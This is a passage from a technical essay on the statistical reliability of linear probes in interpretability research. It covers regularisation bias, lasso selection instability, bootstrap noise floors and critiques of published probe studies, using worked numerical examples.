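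Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already separated these two problems in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, and they argue that a physical interpretation has to be free of both. The later paper requires similar features to get weights of the same sign and comparable size, which seems too strict as a general rule. The mean of a set of masses exceeds their geometric mean by more when the masses are more spread out, so a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other could measure spread correctly, if indirectly. However, the opposite signs do rule out reading each weight separately as the importance of its feature.

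In the glass data, more examples may not be enough to determine the weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so some combination of the 60 features may be exactly constant.

### What a ridge penalty does

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the quantity that the regression minimises. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. Emneby and colleagues derive its effect in principal-component coordinates, where ridge, like least squares, fits each component separately. If example j has position zⱼ along a component and target fⱼ, both centred, the weight on that component minimises

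Σ(w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n).

Setting λ = 0 gives least squares. The penalty has little effect on components whose variance is much larger than λ/n, and it nearly removes those whose variance is much smaller.

For their birth-year probe, Emneby and colleagues used a penalty of λ = 10,000 with n = 8,000 prompts, so λ/n is 1.25. They chose the penalty by its effect when they intervened on the network. It reduces the weight that noise alone would typically produce along the low-variance direction from about 0.08 to about 0.001, while the weight on the top component barely changes. The probe's held-out error also fell, from 0.38 to 0.28.

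As λ grows, the variance in each denominator becomes negligible, so every component's covariance with the target is divided by nearly the same large number. The probe's direction therefore converges to the direction of covariance with the target. A component uncorrelated with the target still gets a weight of zero, however high its variance, so this is not the direction of greatest variance. When the target is a true/false label, the covariance is proportional to the difference between the two class averages, so a very strongly penalised ridge probe has nearly the mean-difference direction.

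In the running example, ridge adds α = λ/n to each diagonal entry of the correlation matrix. The true weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. With α = 0.1, ridge multiplies the sum by 1.99/2.09 = 0.95 and the difference by 0.01/0.11 = 0.09, so the weights become about (0.52, 0.43).

| α | Average weights | Standard error of each (n = 100) | Expected squared error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
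| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.71 | 1.020 |
| 0.02 | (0.66, 0.33) | 0.24 | 1.013 |
| 0.1 | (0.52, 0.43) | 0.08 | 1.016 |
| 1 | (0.34, 0.33) | 0.03 | 1.121 |

At α = 0.1 the weights are stable, with a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.71. They are also wrong, since the average estimate of w₁ is about six standard errors from the true value. A researcher who refitted the probe on fresh data would get nearly the same weights every time and would reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the two features matter about equally. More data don't correct this if α stays at 0.1, because the probe's weights would still be (0.52, 0.43) with unlimited data.

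### Why the best penalty for prediction may be the wrong one

Researchers normally choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data. In the running example with n = 100, this is α = 0.02, and the probe then puts on average a third of its total weight on a feature with no effect. Shrinking the difference between the weights improves prediction because it removes a lot of variance, and the bias it adds barely affects the predictions, since x₁ and x₂ almost never differ. But someone who wants to know which feature matters needs to know that difference.

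The best α for prediction falls in proportion to 1/n. With 5,000 examples it is 0.0004, and the average weights are (0.98, 0.02). So ridge with a retuned penalty does recover the right weights, but only at about the sample size where least squares would also be adequate.

Held-out data are also poor at distinguishing between explanations. Even if we could compare the true weights (1, 0) directly with the even split (0.5, 0.5), their expected squared errors would be 1 and 1.005. We would need about 3,200 validation examples for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

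Sharma and colleagues also found that accuracy was insensitive to α in their physics data. Test accuracy rose slightly as α increased to between 0.01 and 0.1, and fell clearly only above that range. At α = 0.1, with ten examples per feature, the weights varied much less between samples and most of the alternating signs were gone. But the pattern of weights can change drastically with α while accuracy stays nearly the same, and they conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpretation.

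They also observe that the ridge weights tended to have the same signs as the features' individual correlations with the target. The strong-penalty limit explains this, because the weights there are those correlations shrunk by a common factor. Smooth ridge weights may therefore look plausible largely because of the penalty. A researcher could have calculated the individual correlations without fitting a regression.

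The VIF does not detect this problem. For ridge, Sharma and colleagues use a version in which each component contributes variance in proportion to λₖ/(λₖ + α)², where λₖ is the component's eigenvalue. This expression peaks at 1/(4α), when λₖ = α, so no ridge VIF can exceed 1/(4α). On both physics datasets and several others, including wine quality and online news, the highest VIF came close to this limit over a wide range of penalties. Sharma and colleagues suggest the limit as a practical guide, and an α of 0.025 is enough to guarantee a VIF of at most 10. The limit is a fine guide to variance, but the VIF does not measure the bias that ridge adds. In the running example, α = 0.1 lowers the VIF from 50 to 0.64 but moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0.52, 0.43).

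Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that ridge solutions on a glass model were not concise enough to interpret physically. They got usable models only after reducing the number of features, the approach they favour for their own purposes. The difficulty then becomes deciding which of several near-duplicate features to keep.

### Letting the lasso choose

The lasso, a regression that penalises absolute weights, automates this decision by setting many weights to exactly zero. With two features, it minimises half the mean squared error plus t(|w₁| + |w₂|). If t is large enough, both weights are zero. As t falls, the feature with the larger absolute covariance with the target gets a nonzero weight first.

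In samples of 100 examples from the running example, c₁ exceeds c₂ by 0.01 on average, but the gap has a standard error of 0.014, so the wrong feature enters first in about 24% of samples. At t = 0.5, the lasso selects only x₁ in about 64% of samples, only x₂ in 15%, and both in the rest. A researcher with one sample will therefore usually see a single selected feature, with no sign of whether it is the right one. It takes about 1,100 examples to reduce the chance of a wrong first choice to 1%.

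With unlimited data, the lasso gives (1 − t, 0), which has the right feature but a weight that is somewhat too small. The lasso does not always find the right features, even with unlimited data. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) proves that the irrepresentable condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right features and signs as the data grow. To check this condition, one regresses each irrelevant feature on all the relevant ones, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's true weight, and adds up the results. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. The running example only just satisfies the condition, with a total of 0.99.

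Features don't need to be near-duplicates to violate it. Suppose two uncorrelated features both have a true weight of 1, and a third, irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Regressing the third feature on the other two gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. The third feature has the largest covariance with the target, so it enters the model first, and it keeps a nonzero weight at every positive penalty that leaves any feature in the model, even with unlimited data. All three VIFs are below 4, so the usual check for multicollinearity wouldn't detect a problem. With unlimited data, least squares would give the third feature a weight of zero.

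Nobody can verify the condition for a real probe without already knowing which features are relevant. The lasso also selects at most as many features as there are examples (Zou and Hastie, 2005, *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*), so a lasso probe fitted to 64 statements can use at most 64 of 2,048 entries, however many carry the information. Its selection also depends on the axes, because rotating the activations changes the sum of absolute weights. A ridge probe rotates along with the activations, because the sum of squared weights stays the same. The lasso therefore makes more sense on named features than on residual-stream coordinates.

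### The elastic net and the grouping effect

Zou and Hastie were concerned with gene activity data, where a study might measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated. The lasso tends to select one gene from such a group, more or less arbitrarily, while a biologist would want the whole group.

The difference between the penalties is clearest when two features are identical. Zou and Hastie prove that ridge must then give them equal weights. The lasso has no unique answer, because any split of the total weight between them, including all of it on one feature, gives the same predictions and the same penalty.

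Their elastic net uses both penalties. It minimises the squared error plus λ₁ times the sum of absolute weights plus λ₂ times the sum of squared weights, and then multiplies the result by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage. The first penalty drops features, and the second makes correlated features enter together with similar weights, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. They also prove a bound on it. Before the final rescaling, if two features have weights of the same sign, then

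|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Σ|y| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the features, Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute target values, and each feature is scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. As ρ approaches 1, the permitted difference goes to zero.

The bound is useful for understanding that limit, but not for estimating an actual difference. In the running example, with 100 examples and λ₂ = 0.1, it allows the two weights to differ by about 16 in the units used so far. If we add a lasso penalty with t = 0.1, the actual solution with unlimited data is (0.47, 0.38), a difference of 0.09. Rescaling changes this to (0.52, 0.42), which is almost the ridge solution. The lasso alone, with the same t, would give (0.9, 0).

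Whether grouping helps depends on the true weights. If they were (0.5, 0.5), the elastic net would be about right and the lasso would be misleading. If they were (1, 0), the reverse would be true. Zou and Hastie point out that each penalty corresponds to a prior belief about the weights. Ridge corresponds to a normal distribution around zero, and the lasso to a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. When the data provide little information about how to divide a total between two features, the prior mostly determines the split. A researcher can still sensibly report a grouped answer, provided they claim only that the group as a whole predicts the target.

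### Tuning the penalty of a probe

Logistic probes usually need some penalty, because an unpenalised probe has no finite best fit when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found perfect separation in 152 of the 168 cases.

Their method standardises each coordinate of the activations and fits a ridge logistic regression at 100 regularisation strengths. It keeps the strength with the highest validation accuracy, or the strongest if several tie, and refits on the training and validation data together. It then divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, to return to the original units, and scales the vector to length one for use in steering. Ties are probably common when a property is easy to classify, as in a dataset of statements about cities where accuracy at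 the best layer is about 99%. In those cases the tie-breaking rule helps determine the weights.

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training and validation examples. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed penalty of about 1/n, scikit-learn's default. Any two of these runs share about 80% of their examples, so directions fitted to entirely fresh samples would be less similar.

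Averaged over layers, the mean-difference direction was even more stable, as expected, since the method amounts to a very strong penalty. But its average accuracy was 7.15 percentage points below that of the tuned probes, compared with 3.52 points below for the probes with the fixed penalty.

Gao and colleagues support the method with a theoretical model in which stability is evidence of correctness. In that model, a probe's weight vector combines a component of length a along the true direction with noise of length s. Two probes fitted to separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about a²/(a² + s²) with each other, and each has a cosine similarity of about a/√(a² + s²) with the true direction. The second value is the square root of the first, so a stability of 0.90 would imply a similarity of about 0.95 to the true direction.

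The inference depends on the model's assumption that features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the running example with α = 0.1, two ridge fits, each on 100 fresh examples, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The formula would put them within about 8 degrees of the true direction, but their average direction is about 40 degrees away from it. Gao and colleagues say that the model is not meant as an exact description of activations. They use it to explain trends in accuracy and stability, which it does reasonably well. It doesn't justify treating a stable probe direction as correct in a real network, where the entries are strongly correlated.

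### Penalties that nobody chose

A probe can have a strong penalty even when its author never mentions one, and one source is the scale of the features. If a researcher multiplies a feature by 10, its weight only needs to be a tenth as large to have the same effect, so the ridge penalty on it is a hundredth as large. Least squares has no penalty, so rescaling doesn't affect it in this way. In the running example with α = 0.1, multiplying x₂ by 10 changes the ridge solution from (0.52, 0.43) to (0.17, 0.82), expressed in the original units. The change of units alone makes the irrelevant feature look nearly five times as important as the real one.

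Residual streams have this problem because a few dozen coordinates can take on extreme values. Gao and colleagues standardise partly to keep a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of penalty. But standardising each coordinate makes the probe's direction depend on the choice of axes, whereas a ridge probe on raw activations finds the same direction however the axes are rotated. It also changes the direction the probe approaches under a strong penalty, from the plain mean difference to the mean difference divided, coordinate by coordinate, by the variance. Both choices are defensible, and papers that report a "truth direction" should state whether they standardised.

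Weight decay, a standard setting when training with gradient descent, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as a ridge penalty. With adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the two are not exactly equivalent, but weight decay still shrinks the weights.

Early stopping has roughly the same effect as ridge, though this is less obvious. Gradient descent on the squared error learns the weight on each principal component at a rate proportional to that component's variance. Starting from zero, after training time T (the number of steps times the learning rate), the weight on a component with variance λₖ has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−λₖT) of its least-squares value. Ridge with penalty α gives the fraction λₖ/(λₖ + α). Both fractions are close to 1 for high-variance components and close to 0 for low-variance ones, and they roughly agree when α =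 1/T.

Suppose someone fits the running example with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after 100 steps, so that T = 10. The sum of the weights has converged, but their difference has reached only 9.5% of its final value. With unlimited data, the weights are (0.55, 0.45), close to what ridge gives with α = 0.1. The prediction error is within half a percent of the minimum, so the training curve looks flat and stopping seems reasonable. The weights would take about 2,300 steps to reach (0.95, 0.05).

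*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) traces the idea to work from 1974 on unstable inverse problems in applied mathematics, and to work from 1989 on training neural networks. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that, for least squares with weights that start at zero, stopping early is exactly equivalent to a generalised ridge regression with a separate penalty for each principal direction. In the example above, the equivalent penalty is about 0.095 on the difference between the weights and practically zero on their sum.

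The implied penalty depends on the optimiser as well as the number of steps. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, study gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They match a training time T to a ridge penalty of 2/T², and prove that the resulting error is at most 1.54 times that of ridge. Training ten times as long therefore weakens the implied penalty a hundredfold with momentum, compared with about tenfold without it.

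## How much do the weights change when the data are resampled?

A lasso fitted to a new sample can select quite different features and still predict equally well, even with thousands of examples. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) showed this with house prices in *Machine Learning*, an introduction for economists. They took 51,808 homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, with 150 variables for each, and chose a lasso penalty using a random tenth of the homes. Then they split all the homes into ten separate groups of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each group with that penalty.

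Each fit dropped more than half of the variables, but a variable that one fit used was often missing from another, and few patterns were stable. R² stayed roughly constant from group to group. The lasso chose more or less by chance among correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area. Mullainathan and Spiess's main lasso model left out the number of dining rooms, and they warn readers not to conclude that dining rooms are unimportant to a home's price.

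The usual confidence interval for held-out accuracy describes one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't measure how much those weights would change with another training sample.

Ten separate groups make a clean test, but they need a lot of data. Researchers who fit probes often have at most a few hundred labelled examples, so they resample those.

### Bootstrapping a probe

The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one. For a probe with n labelled examples, it goes like this:

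1. Fit the probe to all n examples and keep its weight vector.
2. Draw n examples at random from the same n, with replacement. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Refit the probe on this resample, repeating every step that used the data, including any standardisation and the choice of penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ideally a few hundred times, and compare the resulting weight vectors.

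The spread of a single weight across the resamples estimates its standard error. In the running example (two features with correlation 0.99, true weights (1, 0), 100 examples), a least-squares bootstrap would typically give a spread of about 0.7 for each weight, which matches the true standard error.

Researchers usually measure the stability of a whole direction by cosine similarity, either between pairs of resamples or between each resample and the full-data fit. For a lasso, they often use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both selected sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten that share six features have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, and they would need to share nine for an overlap above 0.7.

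Cosine similarity treats all directions equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. In the running example, two least-squares fits on separate samples of 100 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.60, but their scores on new examples correlate at about 0.99. Reporting both numbers is useful because a low cosine similarity with a high score correlation means that the predictions are stable even though the weight vector isn't.

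### Moral directions and the noise floor

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concepts, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on activations from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe had 2,048 weights and was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a matched neutral one. For each concept and layer, Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probe on 200 bootstrap resamples of the pairs and called its direction stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the full-data direction. Directions in layers 0 to 5 mostly fell short, at 0.74 to 0.80, but nearly every direction from layer 6 onwards passed.

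These values look high for 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, but even pure noise would give something similar. Suppose the activations had no relation to the labels. In so many dimensions, the difference between the two sentences of each pair would be a random vector nearly perpendicular to all the others. The mean-difference direction is the average of these n vectors. If a resample includes pair i a total of kᵢ times, its cosine similarity with the full-data direction is

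Σkᵢ / √(n Σkᵢ²).

The counts add up to n, and their squares add up to about 2n, so the cosine is about 1/√2, or 0.71. Directions from two fresh samples would have a cosine of about zero.

The floor is higher for a classifier that separates its training examples perfectly, because it depends little on how often each example appears. It roughly averages the distinct pairs, which are 63% of the total, and this gives √0.63, or 0.80. So the threshold of 0.8 is about where a probe fitted to noise could land. (Real activations vary unevenly and the moral probes stopped after 50 training passes, so the exact floor will differ.)

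By the same reasoning, if mean-difference directions from two fresh samples would have a cosine of ρ, the bootstrap cosine is about 1/√(2 − ρ). A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 therefore corresponds to a fresh-sample cosine of only 0.44, and 0.85 corresponds to 0.62.

The same study fitted probes for 15 moral dilemmas, with 16 training pairs each, and lowered the threshold to 0.7 because the samples were smaller. Of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer, 239 passed. By the calculation above, noise alone would give about 0.72, so almost any probe would pass this test.

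I wouldn't conclude that the moral directions are noise, since the probes were nearly perfect on held-out pairs.

Comparing different concepts gives better evidence. The six moral foundations have no training pairs in common, so shared sampling noise can't make their directions similar. Yet the average cosine between them was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, using the same method.

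### Changing only the seed

Probe directions can also depend on the random seed, which typically sets the starting weights and the split between training and test data. Reblitz-Richardson saw this while tracking the six directions through the training of OLMo-2. In an early run without a fixed seed, the average cosine between the directions jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 from checkpoint to checkpoint. Fixing the seed removed the jumps and made the results reproducible, but it couldn't make the directions independent of the seed.

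Rodrigues and Kang measured the effect directly in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026). They studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state, each with 512 dimensions. On Sudoku, they fitted probes to predict whether a digit breaks the rule for its row, column or 3 × 3 box, using five seeds for each.

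Probes for the same violation with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, compared with about 0.95 for probes for different violations with the same seed, so changing the seed moved the direction further than changing the property. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that all three probes decode a shared "constraint violation" direction. That is plausible, but probes fitted to the same cells also share sampling errors, which would make them look alike. Comparing a row probe from one seed with a column probe from another would separate the two explanations.

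An agreement of 0.71 is low for 32,400 training cells, or 63 per dimension. One possible reason is that the cells aren't independent, since they come from only 400 grids.

On mazes, the agreement between seeds ranged from good to none at all:

| Property of a maze cell | Accuracy, high-level state | Seed agreement | Accuracy, low-level state | Seed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0% | 0.79 | 100.0% | 0.84 |
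| On the best path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Corner on the path | 81.0% | 0.19 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 89.8% | 0.34 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so the dead-end probes on the high-level state were no more alike than random vectors, although they were right 83.5% of the time. Accuracy also does not reliably show which directions are stable. On the low-level state, the dead-end probe was more accurate than the junction probe, but its direction was much less reproducible.

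### Resampling only half of the data

A concept activation vector, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. Researchers often repeat the training with several random sets to see how much the vector changes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this variability mathematically and tested the result on four types of data. The variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical deviation.

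The reason is easiest to see for a mean-difference vector. With m concept examples and N random ones, its variance along any direction is

s²/m + s²/N,

if both groups have variance s² along that direction. Redrawing the random examples reveals only the second term. With 50 concept examples and 1,000 random ones, the first term is 0.020s² and the second is 0.001s², so the researcher sees about a twentieth of the total variance. Adding random examples makes the vectors from different runs converge, but they converge on a vector that still depends on which 50 concept examples the researcher happened to collect. A full bootstrap has to resample both groups.

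### The hallucination neurons

Resampling is particularly important when a paper names individual neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons predicts when a language model will make up an answer, and that changing their activity changes the model's behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

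They sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). They kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. For each question, they measured how much every feed-forward neuron contributed to its layer's output, which gave 348,160 features. They then trained a logistic probe with a lasso penalty to predict whether the answers were right, and called the neurons with nonzero weights "hallucination neurons".

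Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for claims of this kind:

1. Correlation: how many selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron? More than about 30% is a warning sign.
2. Bootstrap stability: is the average Jaccard overlap between resamples at least 0.7?
3. Lasso against ridge: do at least half of the selected neurons also rank at the top of a ridge probe?
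4. Control intervention: does suppressing the selected neurons have more effect than suppressing random neurons from the same layers?
5. Overlap across datasets and models: does the same procedure select some of the same neurons elsewhere?

On Gemma, the selected neurons predicted errors well on two of the three datasets but did badly on the first three diagnostics:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Correlation above 0.7 | Jaccard overlap | Also top-ranked by ridge |
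|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selected set. In the fifth diagnostic, the TriviaQA and BioASQ probes shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce among 348,160, but the BioASQ and NQ-Open probes shared none. The NQ-Open probe still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two probes with no neurons in common can evidently detect much of the same signal.

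The interventions had small effects. Zeroing nine selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2% (p < 0.001). But zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop didn't depend on choosing those nine. On BioASQ, zeroing selected neurons lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7% (p = 0.026), while accuracy was 50.4% after zeroing random neurons. Both p-values compare zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, so they don't test whether those neurons matter more than random ones, although Cavus and colleagues describe the effects as significant beyond the random baseline.

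The Jaccard values are rough because the bootstrap used only five resamples, which give ten overlapping pairs. BioASQ's 0.69 is indistinguishable from the threshold of 0.7. When four neurons are selected, swapping one lowers the Jaccard value from 1 to 0.6.

High correlations can also arise by chance when there are many features and few examples. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a typical neuron would correlate above 0.7 with about one other neuron by chance with 35 examples. With 50 examples, only about one neuron in 200 would have any such partner. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many questions survived their filter, but they started with 2,000, so it was probably well over 50. However, neuron activity is often far from normally distributed. Two neurons that respond strongly to the same single question and hardly at all to the others will have a correlation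 near 1, whatever the sample size. It would help to know how many unselected neurons have a partner above 0.7, since such partners might be just as common among them.

A correlation of 0.7 isn't extreme, as it gives a variance inflation factor of only about 2. The stronger evidence is that the lasso selected different neurons on resampled data, ridge ranked other neurons higher, and probes worked across datasets without sharing neurons. These results support the paper's conclusion that the probe detects hallucination but doesn't locate it in particular neurons.

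### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) proposes a more systematic use of resampling, in which features are selected using many lasso fits instead of a single fit that is checked afterward. The researcher draws about 100 random subsamples, each with half of the examples, and fits a lasso to each over a range of penalties. For every feature and penalty, the researcher records the share of subsamples in which the lasso selects that feature. The method keeps the features whose highest share across the penalties exceeds a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

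The method comes with a bound on the expected number of irrelevant features that it keeps:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of features and q is the average number that the lasso selects from a subsample. With 348,160 neurons, q = 10 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.0004, which looks like near-certainty. But the proof assumes that the lasso is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant features (more precisely, that they are exchangeable), and that it does no worse than random guessing. An irrelevant neuron that closely tracks a relevant one breaks the first assumption, because the lasso selects it far more often than the rest.

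In the running example, with 100 examples, a lasso penalty of t = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8, stability selection keeps only x₁ in about 59% of datasets. In about 12% it keeps only x₂, which has no effect on the target, and in the rest it keeps neither. All the subsamples come from the same 100 examples, so if x₂ happens to have the higher covariance with the target in those examples, it will tend to have the higher covariance in the subsamples too.

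The method is more likely to select nothing when the groups of near-duplicate neurons are larger. If ten neurons carry the same signal and the lasso picks one of them at random each time, each neuron is selected in about 10% of fits and none passes the threshold, even though every fit relies on the group. Selecting nothing is less misleading than naming an arbitrary neuron, but a researcher could mistake it for the absence of a signal. They could avoid this by grouping correlated neurons first and counting how often the lasso selects each group.

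### Does the subspace stay put?

A probe's weight vector may change direction a lot between resamples but stay within one plane. In that case, the plane could be worth reporting even if the vector isn't.

Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has no directions left. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV. When the largest angle is small, the subspaces nearly coincide, even if the columns of U and V look quite different.

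Sampling error often changes individual eigenvectors of a covariance matrix much more than the subspace they span. Suppose the three largest eigenvalues are 2.00, 1.95 and 0.10, and sampling error changes the matrix by at most 0.10 in any direction. The first two eigenvalues differ by only 0.05, so the error can rotate their eigenvectors by any angle within the plane they span. The plane itself is stable because the gap between the second and third eigenvalues is 1.85. A common form of the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the sine of the largest principal angle between the original and estimated planes by twice the error divided by this gap. The bound here is about 0.11, so the plane moves by at most about 6 degrees.

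*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) turns this into a test for probes, called the Spectral Identifiability Principle. The test compares the estimation error with the eigengap, the drop from the last eigenvalue inside the subspace to the first one outside it. Under the principle, the subspace and the probe count as stable if the error is smaller than the gap. Huang notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. He confirmed the principle's predictions on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 examples.

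Requiring the error to be smaller than the gap between the eigenvalues is too lenient in the worst case. If two eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and an error of 0.6 could lower the first to 1.4 and raise the second to 1.6. This would reverse their order and turn the top direction by 90 degrees. Requiring the error to be less than half the gap rules out this reversal.

A more serious problem is that the matrix in the test is the average of hhᵀ over the activations h, which doesn't involve the labels. The test therefore shows whether the directions with the largest activations are stable, and these may be unrelated to the property. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, one direction has nearly all the variance and would probably pass easily for almost any dataset. But that wouldn't make the weights of the birth-year probe more trustworthy, since that probe pointed along a direction with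 hardly any variance.

Computing principal angles between the subspaces that the probes themselves span would be more informative. For example, a researcher could fit the six moral directions on two separate halves of the data and compare the two spans. Reblitz-Richardson instead reports the number of dimensions needed to describe the six directions, which is five at every layer of all three models tested. As the paper acknowledges, six random directions would give the same number. Two sets of directions can also need the same number of dimensions but span entirely different subspaces.

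### What the bootstrap misses

In high dimensions, bootstrapping can turn a least-squares problem with a unique solution into one with many. The birth-year probe's training set had 6,400 prompts for 4,096 dimensions, enough for a unique fit. But a bootstrap resample would contain only about 4,045 distinct prompts, which is too few. The spread of the weights across resamples would then partly reflect which of the equally good solutions the fitting routine returned.

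Mullainathan and Spiess caution that the bootstrap fails in many cases where the penalty is tuned on the data. One reason is that copies of the same example can end up in both the training and validation parts of a resample. Memorising examples then improves the validation score, so tuning tends to choose too weak a penalty. Splitting the examples into folds first, and then resampling within each fold, prevents this.

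The examples also have to be independent. If a truth dataset contains "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", resampling individual statements treats two closely related examples as separate evidence, and the weights look more stable than they are. Resampling whole cities, or whole puzzles in the Sudoku case, avoids this problem. Mullainathan and Spiess likewise keep clusters whole when they divide data into training and test sets.

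None of these repairs helps when the problem comes from a feature that all the examples share. The early-layer truth probes that ranked negated statements backwards were trained only on affirmative sentences. Every resample also contains only affirmative sentences, so the bootstrap can't show how the probes respond to "not". It also can't detect bias from a penalty, which can make ridge weights stable but wrong. And a reproducible direction may play no special part in the network's computation. When Rodrigues and Kang removed probe directions from the puzzle-solving network, its performance changed about as little as when they removed random ones.

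Probes trained without labels need particular care, because their objective leaves more open. Contrast-consistent search, the best-known method, appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. It minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second keeps them from both being 0.5. Reversing the sign of the weights and the constant turns each p into 1 − p. If the probabilities already add up to 1, this leaves the loss unchanged, so two equally good fits can have a cosine similarity of −1. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that features unrelated to truth can also satisfy the objective. An unsupervised "truth" direction could therefore stay the same across resamples and still track something other than truth.

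Changing the wording is a better check than resampling on whether a probe depends on what it is meant to detect. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied contrast-consistent search to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs, the statements differed only by the word "not". The study measured how often the probe gave contradictory answers by accepting or rejecting both statements in a pair. As a control, it replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had represented the opposition consistently, as they should if the probe depended on the negation, but not in the other models.

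In a similar test, Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the moral directions from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. Both sets of directions were mean differences computed on the larger OLMo-2 7B. The cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only 0.07 to 0.21. Sampling noise accounts for part of the disagreement, since each concept had just five vignettes. The similarities were all positive, which suggests some common signal, but they are far below the 0.72 to 0.85 from the bootstrap for probes on the same model.

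## Is the activation pattern or the mean difference a better explanation?

Even with unlimited data, a probe can put a large weight on a part of the activation that has no information about the property. Neuroscientists met this problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) proposes converting the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each recording channel varies with the classifier's output. For the most common probes, this pattern points in the same direction as the difference between the two class averages.

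### Why an empty channel can get a large weight

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is h₁ = s + d, where s is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and d is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 2. The second is h₂ = d, which contains no information about truth. A classifier that uses only h₁ is correct about 69% of the time. But h₁ − h₂ = s, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) is always correct. This classifier gives the two entries equally large weights, although only the first depends on truth.

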